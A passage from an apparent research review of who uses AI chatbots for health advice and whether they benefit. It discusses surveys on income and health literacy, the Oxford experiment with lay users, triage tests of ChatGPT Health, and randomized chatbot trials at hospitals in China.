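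Richer people can therefore use AI more while poorer people more often use it to replace care they cannot get. Pew's figures for take-up and Gallup's for reasons allow a rough estimate of the difference. If 28% of poorer adults use AI for health and 32% of those users could not pay for a visit, about 9% of all poorer adults use it for that reason, compared with about 1% of richer adults (2% of 48%). This exaggerates the contrast because Gallup's income groups are more extreme than Pew's, but poorer adults would still have the higher share under milder assumptions. About two-thirds of the poorest users did not mention being unable to pay.

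Estimates of how many people use generative AI for health because of cost depend heavily on how the question is worded. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had been unable to pay for a visit, while PBS, reporting on the same survey, says about three in ten did not want to pay for one. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked an even broader question, and nearly two-thirds of those who used chatbots for health said they did so "to get health information at little to no cost". Someone with good insurance could truthfully say the same, so only the questions about being unable to pay are useful evidence of unmet need.

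The same pattern appears among social media users. In KFF's May poll, 25% of those with incomes under $40,000 gave the lack of a regular or affordable provider as a major reason for looking for health information on social media, compared with 6% of those with incomes of $90,000 or more. About 40% of lower-income adults use social media for health information at least monthly, a larger share than use AI. For many of them, the alternative to a chatbot may be a video by a stranger, so even a mediocre chatbot could be an improvement.

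Better-off people often use AI alongside a doctor. In Gallup's survey, 59% of recent users had looked something up with AI before seeing a doctor, and 56% had done so afterwards. Of those who had used AI for health, 46% said it made them more confident talking to a provider. Only people who see a provider can get these benefits.

### Health literacy

In a survey of older Americans, people who struggle with medical information were more likely than others to have used ChatGPT for it. Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*, surveyed 574 adults aged 50 and over, and 63% had used ChatGPT for medical information. The share was 79% among people with inadequate health literacy and 60% among the rest. After adjustment for age, schooling and other characteristics, the odds of use (the number of users for each non-user) were 2.36 times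 as high for people with inadequate health literacy, with a confidence interval of 1.30 to 4.52.

People with graduate degrees also had 2.57 times the odds of use of people with a high-school education or less. The two findings are compatible because the adjustment compares people with similar schooling. Among equally educated people, those who find medical information harder to follow may have more reason to ask for a plain explanation.

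The sample is a serious limitation, because Reading Turchioe and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, and 70% of them had a university degree. Someone with poor health literacy who regularly takes online surveys is probably more comfortable with computers than most older people with poor health literacy. Other results are less encouraging. *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT*, a survey of the general public, found no independent link between health literacy and using ChatGPT for health, but postgraduates had 2.8 times the odds of using it this way compared with people with a high-school education. Matthes and colleagues' European survey also found no link between health literacy and the intention to use AI. Poor health literacy may not stop people from asking a chatbot, but they may still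 be unable to judge its reply.

### Seeing a doctor afterwards

In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. About 12% of all adults had used AI for a physical health question in the past year and not followed up. The share was highest, 21%, among adults under 30. Among people who had used AI for mental health, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional.

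Some of these people did not need a doctor, and others may have been unable to pay for one. Of the 58%, some would have gone to the doctor anyway, and many were probably looking up a problem before an appointment they had already made.

Gallup asked recent users more directly about skipped visits. The question was whether, because of what AI told them, they "did not go see a healthcare provider" they otherwise would have seen in the past 30 days (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Of 2,407 respondents, 14% said yes. Raynes and Maese put this at 14 million adults. But West Health (2026) estimates that 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million, so the percentage is safer to rely on than the total.

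This question counts people who replaced a visit with a chatbot, but not those who would have gone without a visit anyway. An uninsured man who would not have seen a doctor must answer "no", even if he relied entirely on a chatbot. The 14% therefore reflects the behavior of people with some access to care more than that of people with none. It also includes both visits that people were right to skip and visits they needed. When Gallup asked about benefits, 19% of AI health users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, but patients often have little basis for judging which tests were unnecessary.

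### Trust and privacy

Most people who use AI for health rate it positively. In Pew's survey, 47% of chatbot health users called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. KFF found that 92% of people who used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied, though only 19% were very satisfied.

Estimates of trust are further apart. In KFF's March poll, 69% of those who used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who did not use it. Gallup found that only 33% of recent users trusted the information, but it also let people say they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and another 33% did. Only 4% trusted it strongly, so many people evidently act on advice they have doubts about. About one in ten recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe.

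Trust in AI and confidence in judging its answers also vary between social groups. NORC's *One Year Later* reports that people without regular access to care, who are least able to check AI's advice with a professional, trust it slightly more. In KFF's May poll, college graduates and people with incomes of $90,000 or more were more likely than others to feel able to tell whether health information from chatbots is true, though KFF did not test whether they could. If their confidence is justified, the same answers will be safer for them than for people with less schooling.

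Privacy concerns are common, but many people who use AI for health still share medical information with it. In KFF's March poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Of those who had used AI for health, 41% had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes. Among those who had uploaded it, 65% were concerned about its privacy, but only a quarter were "very concerned". Pew found that 29% of chatbot health users would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, while 26% would be uncomfortable.

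Several companies now sell health chatbots that connect to medical records, which give the chatbot more information. People who have seldom seen a doctor have few test results to share. Their sparse records may therefore matter more to the gap between rich and poor than privacy concerns do.

### What usage records add

Companies can measure use from the messages people type instead of relying on their memories. OpenAI reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care. About a quarter of its more than 800 million regular users ask about health care in a given week, and more than 40 million do so every day. These figures come from a company report that also proposes policies in OpenAI's interest, and outside researchers cannot check them against the messages.

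OpenAI's figures on rural America include messages from "hospital deserts", which it defines as places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general medical or children's hospital. It reports that people there sent an average of more than 580,000 health messages a week over four weeks in late 2025.

OpenAI's published tables do not fit this figure well. One table gives the number of such messages by state for "a sample month", but the state numbers add up to about 555,000, close to the figure in the text for one week. Either the month or the week is probably a mistake, and the two readings differ by a factor of about four. OpenAI also says that Wyoming sent 4.15% of all messages from these areas, more than any other state, but Wyoming's 3,308 messages are about 0.6% of the total in the state table. The percentages may instead be the share of each state's health messages that came from these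 areas. That would help explain why Wyoming ranks first, since much of the state is far from a hospital.

Even an accurate count of messages could not show who gains. If 10 million people live in these areas, 580,000 messages a week is one for every 17 people, but if 30 million do, it is one for every 52. To tell whether rural Americans use ChatGPT for health more or less than others, one would need the population of these areas and the equivalent rate for people who live near hospitals. Distance from a hospital is also a poor guide to income, since a retired executive may live as far away as a farm worker.

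OpenAI also counts between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including comparing plans, understanding bills and checking eligibility. This use could matter a great deal to uninsured Americans who qualify for help they do not receive. But the total does not separate people applying for Medicaid from employees querying a dental bill, or measure whether anyone gained coverage.

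In a Gallup survey reported by PBS, about four in ten recent users said they had turned to AI because they wanted help outside normal business hours. This is better evidence on after-hours use than OpenAI's figure that seven in ten conversations happen outside clinic hours, because Gallup asked people for their reasons.

### Outside the United States

Surveys outside the United States mostly find more use among people with more schooling or income, although their samples are weaker than the American ones. Şimşek and Güneş (2026), in *Generative AI use and social disparities in pediatric rehabilitation*, surveyed 204 Turkish parents of children with speech and language disorders in October and November 2025. They found that 28.4% had used ChatGPT at least once for information or advice about their child's condition or therapy. The odds of use were 5.2 times as high for parents with a postgraduate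 degree as for those with a high-school education or less. This estimate is very uncertain (confidence interval 1.6 to 17.3) because the sample included fewer than 60 users.

The Turkish survey is unusual because it also tested whether parents turn to ChatGPT in place of regular therapy for their children. Şimşek and Güneş found that parents were more likely to use ChatGPT if their children attended therapy. Compared with parents whose children had never attended, the odds of using it were 4.0 times as high for those whose children attended several times a year, and 2.8 times as high for those whose children attended monthly or weekly. This fits the idea that AI complements care, perhaps because therapy gives parents exercises and terms to ask about, though children who never attend may also have milder problems. Şimşek and Güneş recruited through online parent groups, so the survey probably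 missed many of the families with the least access to either therapy or AI.

*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025 about their use of AI chatbots in general, not only for health. Its figures imply that 85% of graduates and 71% of non-graduates had used one in the past year. Respondents, 69% of whom were graduates, chose to take part after seeing the survey online or in the news, so both shares are probably too high for Italy as a whole. Lack of competence was a key obstacle for 40%. Training in AI strongly predicted whether people used chatbots to learn or create things, but not whether they used them to look up information. Most health questions resemble looking something up, so training may matter less for asking them than for other uses.

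*Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 403 health consumers in Saudi Arabia, found that people with higher incomes used AI for health more often, but the correlation was weak (0.18, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The advice respondents reported most often, at 32.8%, was to see a doctor soon, which is more useful to people who can get an appointment.

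An international survey suggests that the use of chatbots for health may differ little by education among young people. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* found that the association between education and use was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. People in towns were not significantly more likely to use chatbots for health than people in the countryside. But two-thirds of the users were aged 16 to 24, so the survey provides little evidence about the older and poorer people with the greatest need for care.

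Research on what people type to chatbots has also concentrated on richer countries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) analyses about 180,000 ChatGPT conversation logs from four countries in the Global South to measure the privacy risks of sharing health information. It cites earlier research showing that users in regions where families provide much of the support in illness tend to ask general educational questions rather than describe their own symptoms. This protects their privacy but probably makes the advice less specific to them. Comparing the number of health messages between countries would therefore be misleading, because the same number could represent many personal consultations in one country and mostly general reading in another.

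### What self-reports cannot show

Surveys can show who says they use AI and why, but they are poor at measuring how much each user benefits. A person who follows wrong advice and recovers anyway may report being satisfied, while someone who gets a correct but unwelcome answer may not. Gallup found that 11% of recent users believed AI had given them unsafe advice, but this figure leaves out users who didn't notice a problem. People with less medical knowledge are less likely to notice, so the group that received worse advice could report fewer problems.

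Self-reports also lack a comparison. When an uninsured woman says she asked a chatbot because she could not pay for a visit, her answer does not show what she would have done without the chatbot or whether she eventually got treatment. Users and non-users differ in age, health and schooling, any of which could explain a difference in their later health.

Some of these problems would remain even if people had perfect memories, because most users do not know the right answer to their question. Researchers can get around this by giving people a medical case with a known answer and comparing what they conclude with and without a chatbot.

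## Tests of how well members of the public use chatbots on written medical cases

A model can solve a medical case and still leave the person who asked about it with the wrong answer. The person must describe the problem well enough for the model to recognise it, the reply must contain the right suggestion, and the person must pick it out, believe it and act on it. A medical exam question tests little of this, because its writer has already selected the facts that matter.

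Less education could make each of the user's steps harder. Someone who has never heard of a blood clot in the lung has no reason to mention a long flight, and may not know which of three suggested illnesses fits best. A chatbot could offset some of this difficulty by asking for missing details, but only tests with human users can show how much of it remains.

### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran such a test at the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten cases that could happen at home, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They revised each case until they agreed on the right level of care from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed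 the conditions that each case might involve.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two of the cases as if they were the patient. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

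When the researchers gave the full text of the cases directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that the control group's rate was at most about 48%. The control group was also more likely to name a dangerous condition that a doctor would want to rule out.

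The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, which matters more for access than naming the illness. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so many participants would have chosen wrongly even with perfect communication.

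In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Payne, a GP, warns patients that asking an LLM about their symptoms can be dangerous. The study's experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that people were about as bad at choosing care with a chatbot as without one. It also gives a reason to distrust satisfaction surveys, because participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical questions, although they had named fewer of the right conditions.

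### Where the answers got lost

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss happened because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message contained only some of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later.

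In one conversation about a gallstones case, for example, the participant did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. These details point towards gallstones, and without them abdominal pain could have dozens of causes.

In a test case about bleeding around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly advised that participant to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat the two conversations as evidence that very similar messages can receive opposite advice. The missing detail was important because a sudden start is typical of this kind of bleed. But the model was also at fault, because the symptoms both participants reported can mean meningitis, which is an emergency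 too.

The other part of the loss happened after the model made a good suggestion. Participants named a relevant condition at most about half as often as the models mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of them correct. Participants included an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, 38.7% of them correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

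*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found a similar difficulty when ten laypeople and five doctors rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The doctors saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three chatbots favourably. All the laypeople were university students or graduates. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that general education does not equip people to judge medical answers.

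Replacing human participants with simulated ones would make such tests much cheaper, but it would hide the difficulties people have using chatbots. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different cases than people did.

### What the experiment leaves open

Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, but their article reports no results by education. It refers readers to supplementary tables for tests of whether education and other background differences confounded the comparison. Those tests do not address whether graduates benefit more from a chatbot than other people do.

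Suppose that graduates and people with less schooling use the same model, which solves 95% of cases when it has enough information. Graduates give it enough information 90% of the time and pick out the right suggestion 80% of the time, while people with less schooling do so 70% and 60% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 68% for graduates and 40% for the others.

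If the model's medical knowledge became perfect, the rates would rise to 72% and 42%, and the absolute gap would grow slightly. If the model instead asked questions good enough that everybody supplied enough information 90% of the time, people with less schooling would reach 51%, and the gap would shrink from about 28 points to 17. Better questions would therefore do more for equality than better medical knowledge.

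Research on older triage tools does not fill the gap in the evidence. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included only four studies. All were in high-income countries and tested tools that follow fixed rules, not LLMs.

The Oxford cases were invented, which could bias the results in either direction. Real patients can feel where the pain is and can answer follow-up questions that a written case does not cover, so they may describe their problem more fully. But the participants had a written list of symptoms, while real patients must find their own words, perhaps when they are frightened or in pain. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), which analyses a large collection of real health conversations with chatbots, also found incomplete descriptions, so the problem is not limited to invented cases. The conversations also included leading questions,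 which can push a chatbot into agreeing with the user. Only trials with real patients can measure how incomplete descriptions affect their care.

The participants were also volunteers from Prolific, who earned £2.25 each. The sample resembled the UK's adult population in its basic demographics, but probably not in its ease with computers. The control group had an advantage because the NHS website is free, reliable and well known. People in countries without such a site might do worse without a chatbot, which would make the chatbot look better by comparison.

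The models date from 2024, and companies have since released much stronger ones. A stronger model may infer more from a partial description or rank its suggestions more clearly. Later studies have mostly tested newer models without human users or asked people which chatbot they preferred, so they do not show whether the public would now reach better conclusions.

### Half-formed questions

Doctors usually turn a vague complaint into a clear problem by taking a history. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis. Hua and colleagues argue that most tests of medical LLMs begin after the problem has been made clear, and call the untested stage the "preformulation gap".

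Their opening example is a message to ChatGPT from someone who is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. The reply begins with possible causes and advice to sip fluids and eat bland food, then lists warning signs, and asks about the person's age and medical conditions only at the end. If the person has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, the vomiting could be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. A tired patient who stops reading after the advice on fluids may go to bed instead of going to hospital.

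In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that open with a short, misspelled or misleading message. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any question. The problem was greatest when the first message sounded harmless. When the patient's chest hurt, all three models began with emergency warning signs and questions.

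The researchers then added a short instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice. First replies with premature advice fell from nine to zero. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply, so the instruction improved the order of the conversation more than the choice of questions. Each combination ran only once and doctors wrote the patients' messages, so this is a demonstration and not an estimate of how often chatbots fail.

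Anyone can type a similar instruction into a chatbot, but only people who know that the missing details matter are likely to do so. If companies made their chatbots ask for these details by default, it would probably help less-educated users most.

Google researchers built a chatbot that works this way. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, first interviewed people as they tried early versions with their own health questions. Eight of ten preferred a version that asked several questions before answering over one that answered straight away. But when a later version scattered its questions through long answers, only one person in ten replied to them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical.

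The final version of the chatbot shows its questions in one column and its current answer in another. Sayres and colleagues had 130 American adults use both this chatbot and Google's standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The new chatbot asked specific clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the standard one. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns with the new chatbot and 3.3 with the standard one. Participants found the new chatbot more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time.

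Sayres and colleagues did not test whether the answers were more accurate or whether people understood them better. Their participants were also well placed to benefit, since 61% had a university degree. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study in which clarifying questions increased users' trust and confidence but could demand more mental effort. People who read slowly or feel very ill may give up before they get a useful answer.

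### Whether the model or the test is at fault

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The researchers entered the cases themselves, so they tested the product and not its users. The cases covered 30 medical situations, each written once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as blood tests or vital signs. The researchers also varied details such as the patient's race and reassurance from friends, which produced 960 replies in all.

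The result that drew the most attention was that 33 of 64 replies to emergencies (52%) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. The 64 replies came from only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, and 28 of the 33 errors were in the asthma cases. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, all 128 replies recommended sufficiently urgent care. For problems that people could safely watch at home, 65% of replies recommended seeing a doctor.

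ChatGPT Health also responded inconsistently to written cases about suicidal patients. For one patient, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when the case described only symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also included normal test results.

Including test results in the case raised the accuracy of the advice from 55% to 78%, though accuracy did not improve for emergencies. For problems that people could watch at home, the share of replies that recommended seeing a doctor fell from 95% to 34%. The same chatbot may therefore send people with sparse medical records on more unnecessary doctor visits than people with full ones.

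Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the measured failure comes from the test's rules. Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four lettered options, forbade clarifying questions and told it to use only the information in the message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six other models and changed the rules one at a time. The table shows how often the models' advice on the four emergency cases was not urgent enough.

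| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, under the original rules | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the paper that natural wording restores the models' performance, but they withdrew that general claim because of the new results. Across all 60 cases, the models were slightly less accurate when they replied in free text to patients' wording (78.7%) than when they replied under the original rules (81.8%).

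The free-text replies counted as errors were usually more cautious than their scores suggest. A typical reply to the patient with diabetes identified probable ketoacidosis and advised checking glucose and ketones at once, getting medical care that day, and going to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Two of the six models also graded the replies. They had to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they often classed this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a small sample of the replies judged most of them safe, and did not consider the asthma case a clear emergency, although the original test had classed it as one.

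This is a strong objection to using 52% as the share of emergencies that chatbots miss. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its score. The asthma case without test results also scored badly in every format, so changing the format does not remove the problem, unless that case was wrongly labelled an emergency.

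The conditional advice is harder to follow for people with poor access to care. "Check your ketones" helps only someone with test strips, and "get seen today" is easier for a patient whose clinic keeps same-day appointments open. Almost all American emergency departments must examine people whether or not they can pay, but an urgent care clinic can ask for payment first. A reply that doesn't say which of the two to go to may therefore be a bigger problem for an uninsured patient than for an insured one.

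Most questions that people ask about symptoms do not concern emergencies, and the more common error in answering them is too much caution. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 real cases that people had described in an online community. Only two were emergencies, and nearly all the models recognized both every time. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models, up to GPT-5.2, were not more accurate overall. Most errors were in cases that needed only self-care, and when GPT-5.2 was wrong in its reasoning mode, its advice was almost always too urgent.

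The wording of the prompt also affects this caution. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, models recognised 13% of self-care cases with an ordinary prompt and 30% with one based on how people make decisions in practice. Unnecessary appointments cost uninsured hourly workers the most, because they have to cover the fee and can also lose pay.

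## Field trials that gave patients an AI adviser

Participants in the Oxford experiment only pretended to be ill, and none had to see a doctor afterwards. In June 2025 Chen and colleagues gave a chatbot to real patients at a large public hospital in Sichuan, in south-west China, shortly before their appointments. Most of the hospital's patients live in the countryside, and 44% of those in the trial were farmers, who seldom appear in studies of AI. But everyone in the trial had already booked a specialist, so it tested the chatbot as a complement to care and cannot show what a chatbot does for someone with no doctor to see.

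### How the Sichuan trial worked

Patients at this hospital book specialists directly, with no GP to refer them or explain their condition, and the average consultation lasts about nine minutes. As soon as patients booked online, they were randomly assigned to get a link to a free chatbot or not, and the hospital sent those who got the link a message encouraging them to use it. Patients booked about 25 hours ahead on average, so they had time to describe their symptoms to the chatbot and ask it questions.

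Chen and colleagues preregistered the trial. They randomly assigned 117 of the 179 doctors to an "exposed" group and the other 62 to an "unexposed" group. They then gave the link to a randomly chosen half of the patients who booked with exposed doctors. No patient of an unexposed doctor got it.

Comparing patients of the same doctor who did and did not receive the link measures the effect of offering the chatbot, because differences between doctors cancel out. The trial included unexposed doctors to detect spillovers. If seeing some patients with AI advice had changed how exposed doctors treated all their patients, their patients without the link would have differed from the unexposed doctors' patients.

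The main analysis covers 11,666 completed visits to exposed doctors, 5,828 by patients with the link and 5,838 by patients without it. Patients missed 6.6% of appointments, at similar rates with and without the link, so the chatbot did not lead patients to skip their visits.

### Cautious about medicines, free with tests

In two-thirds of messages, patients described symptoms and asked what was wrong. More than 80% of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply, so the chatbot rarely received details that patients had left out of their first message.

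Patients mentioned diagnostic tests in 8.5% of their messages, but the chatbot brought them up in 58.2% of its replies. When it did, it recommended them without a warning 94.5% of the time. It recommended ordinary medicines without a warning 19.1% of the time, antibiotics 7.8% and traditional Chinese medicine 3.8%.

Chen and colleagues attribute this slant to AI companies' fear of legal trouble. A company could face a lawsuit over a harmful drug recommendation, while the patient or the insurer pays for an unnecessary test. When the researchers sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, each recommended tests without a warning at least 92% of the time. For ordinary medicines, the rate ranged from 10% to 56%. The researchers regard this variation as a sign of companies' choices, since the medical evidence is the same for every model.

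Good medical practice could also explain part of the slant. A doctor who has not examined a patient would suggest a test before a drug and warn against taking antibiotics without a prescription. Some of the variation between models comes from the scoring, which counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as a recommendation.

### What offering the chatbot changed

Patients who got the link received fewer prescriptions and more tests, as expected from the chatbot's advice. The last column of the table shows the estimated effect on patients who used the chatbot.

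| Outcome of the visit | Average | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −26.7 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points | −12.9 points |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points | −8.9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16.1 points |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7.0 points |

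The fall in return visits could be due to chance. Spending on medicines fell by about 7 yuan a visit and spending on tests rose by about 6, though the rise could also be due to chance. Total spending averaged 206 yuan (about $29) and did not change significantly. The margin of error is about 7% in either direction, so the trial rules out a large change in cost but not a modest one.

The effects were much larger among patients whose doctors told the researchers that medical knowledge patients get elsewhere is "very helpful". For these patients, the link raised testing by about 9 points and lowered prescriptions by about 10, compared with less than 1 point and 3.5 points for other doctors' patients. A patient therefore benefits more from AI advice if the doctor is willing to listen. If doctors listen more readily to educated patients, equal use of a chatbot would still produce unequal results,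 but the trial did not test this.

### From the offer to the people who used it

Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had a link, or 17.1%. As with Medicaid in the Oregon lottery, dividing the effect of the offer by take-up gives the effect on the people who used the chatbot:

4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27 points

The method assumes that the link and the hospital's message had no effect on people who never opened the chatbot. If the message alone made some of them more doubtful about medicines and lowered their prescriptions by 1 point, the effect on users would be about 22 points instead of 27.

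The estimate also applies only to the kind of patient who chose to use the chatbot. People who ignored the link might have responded more strongly or not at all, so the effect could be larger or smaller than 27 points if everyone used it.

Some patients without the link may have asked another chatbot. Unexposed doctors guessed that 16% of their patients had used AI before the visit. If that is roughly right, the trial compared this chatbot with a mixture of no AI and other AI, and its effect compared with no AI at all could be larger than the trial measured.

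Even so, 27 points is a surprisingly large effect for what was usually a single reply. If users would otherwise have got a prescription as often as the average patient, only about 60% of them got one. The margin of error is about 7 points either way.

### Who used it

Five in six patients did not use the chatbot, although it was free and the link arrived on their phones. Age made the largest difference. A 60-year-old was roughly 18 percentage points less likely to use it than an otherwise similar 30-year-old. Men were 5.5 points more likely to use it than women, and first-time patients 2.4 points more likely than returning ones. People with formal jobs were about 7 points more likely to use it than farmers of the same age and sex. The unadjusted gap is probably wider, because farmers in China tend to be older.

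These differences matter more because people who did not use the chatbot gained nothing from other people's use. Patients without the link got the same care whether or not their doctor was seeing other patients who had it, and exposed doctors' prescribing and testing matched their colleagues' again as soon as the trial ended. If farmers and employees who used the chatbot responded equally, offering it would have lowered prescriptions by about 2 points more among employees (7 points of extra take-up × 27). Spillovers may appear as use spreads, however. Fewer than one in ten of the exposed doctors' online patients used the chatbot, and doctors might change their habits if half did.

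Chen and colleagues conclude that AI tools may mainly benefit people who are already advantaged, and so widen health disparities. Their evidence only partly supports this. They report patients' occupations but not their incomes or schooling, and young men are not necessarily well off. They also compare the chatbot's effects across types of doctor but not types of patient, so it is unknown whether farmers and office workers who used it got the same change in care.

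The trial also left out patients who had not booked online, who made about a third of the hospital's outpatient visits. They are probably older and less used to phones than those who booked online, so including them would probably have widened the gaps in use.

### Whether the changes were good for patients

The trial's unequal effects are unequal benefits only if they helped patients. Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions could be an improvement. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment in which patients of higher social status were less likely to be advised to have unnecessary treatment. If the same is true in Sichuan, poorer patients such as farmers have more unnecessary treatment to avoid and might even gain more from the chatbot's caution. But patients may have needed some of the missing prescriptions, and the trial measured no health outcome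 apart from return visits.

The extra tests are more likely to burden the poor. Judging by the trial's averages, tests came to about 400 yuan per visit that included any, and medicines to about 90 yuan per visit with a prescription, at list prices before insurance. China's insurance for rural residents generally pays a smaller share of such bills than its insurance for employees, so a farmer may pay more than an office worker for the same scan. A test can also mean another day away from work. But a test that finds the problem at the first visit may save a long journey back to the hospital, which would explain the possible fall in return visits.

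The preference for tests may also persist after patients lose access to the chatbot. Between October and December 2025, months after the links had expired, patients who had been given one were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test when they visited, though this result is only borderline statistically significant. The difference in prescriptions had disappeared.

In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with the link said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. Patients with the link were also somewhat less satisfied, though that difference could be due to chance. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and fewer of those with the link did. Hospital records showed no difference between the groups in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests that doctors ordered.

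Patients may be treating a chatbot's reply as a second opinion. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients who kept diaries for four weeks, and found that they used chatbots both to understand decisions and to negotiate them with their doctors. Doctors in Sichuan seemed to find such patients easier to deal with. Exposed doctors were slightly more likely than unexposed ones to say that patients described their symptoms very clearly, but this evidence is weak because only 171 doctors answered.

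### Chatbots that prepare the doctor as well

In an early trial, published in 2024, reception nurses at a hospital in Wuhan used an LLM trained on 35,000 conversations between nurses and patients. Patients were more satisfied when the nurses had its help, according to Yale Scientific. Later trials let patients talk to a chatbot themselves.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. PreA asks about the patient's symptoms and history, then writes a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests for the specialist to read before the consultation. The researchers randomly assigned patients in waiting rooms to use PreA alone, to use it with a staff member's help, or to see the doctor as usual. They analysed data from 2,069 people, of whom 37% had incomes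 below 2,000 yuan a month and 15% had no more than primary schooling.

Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it, a fall of 29%. Patients who used PreA also rated ease of communication with the doctor higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44. Help from staff made no difference, which is encouraging for people with little digital experience, although everyone in the trial had to be able to communicate by phone or have a relative who could.

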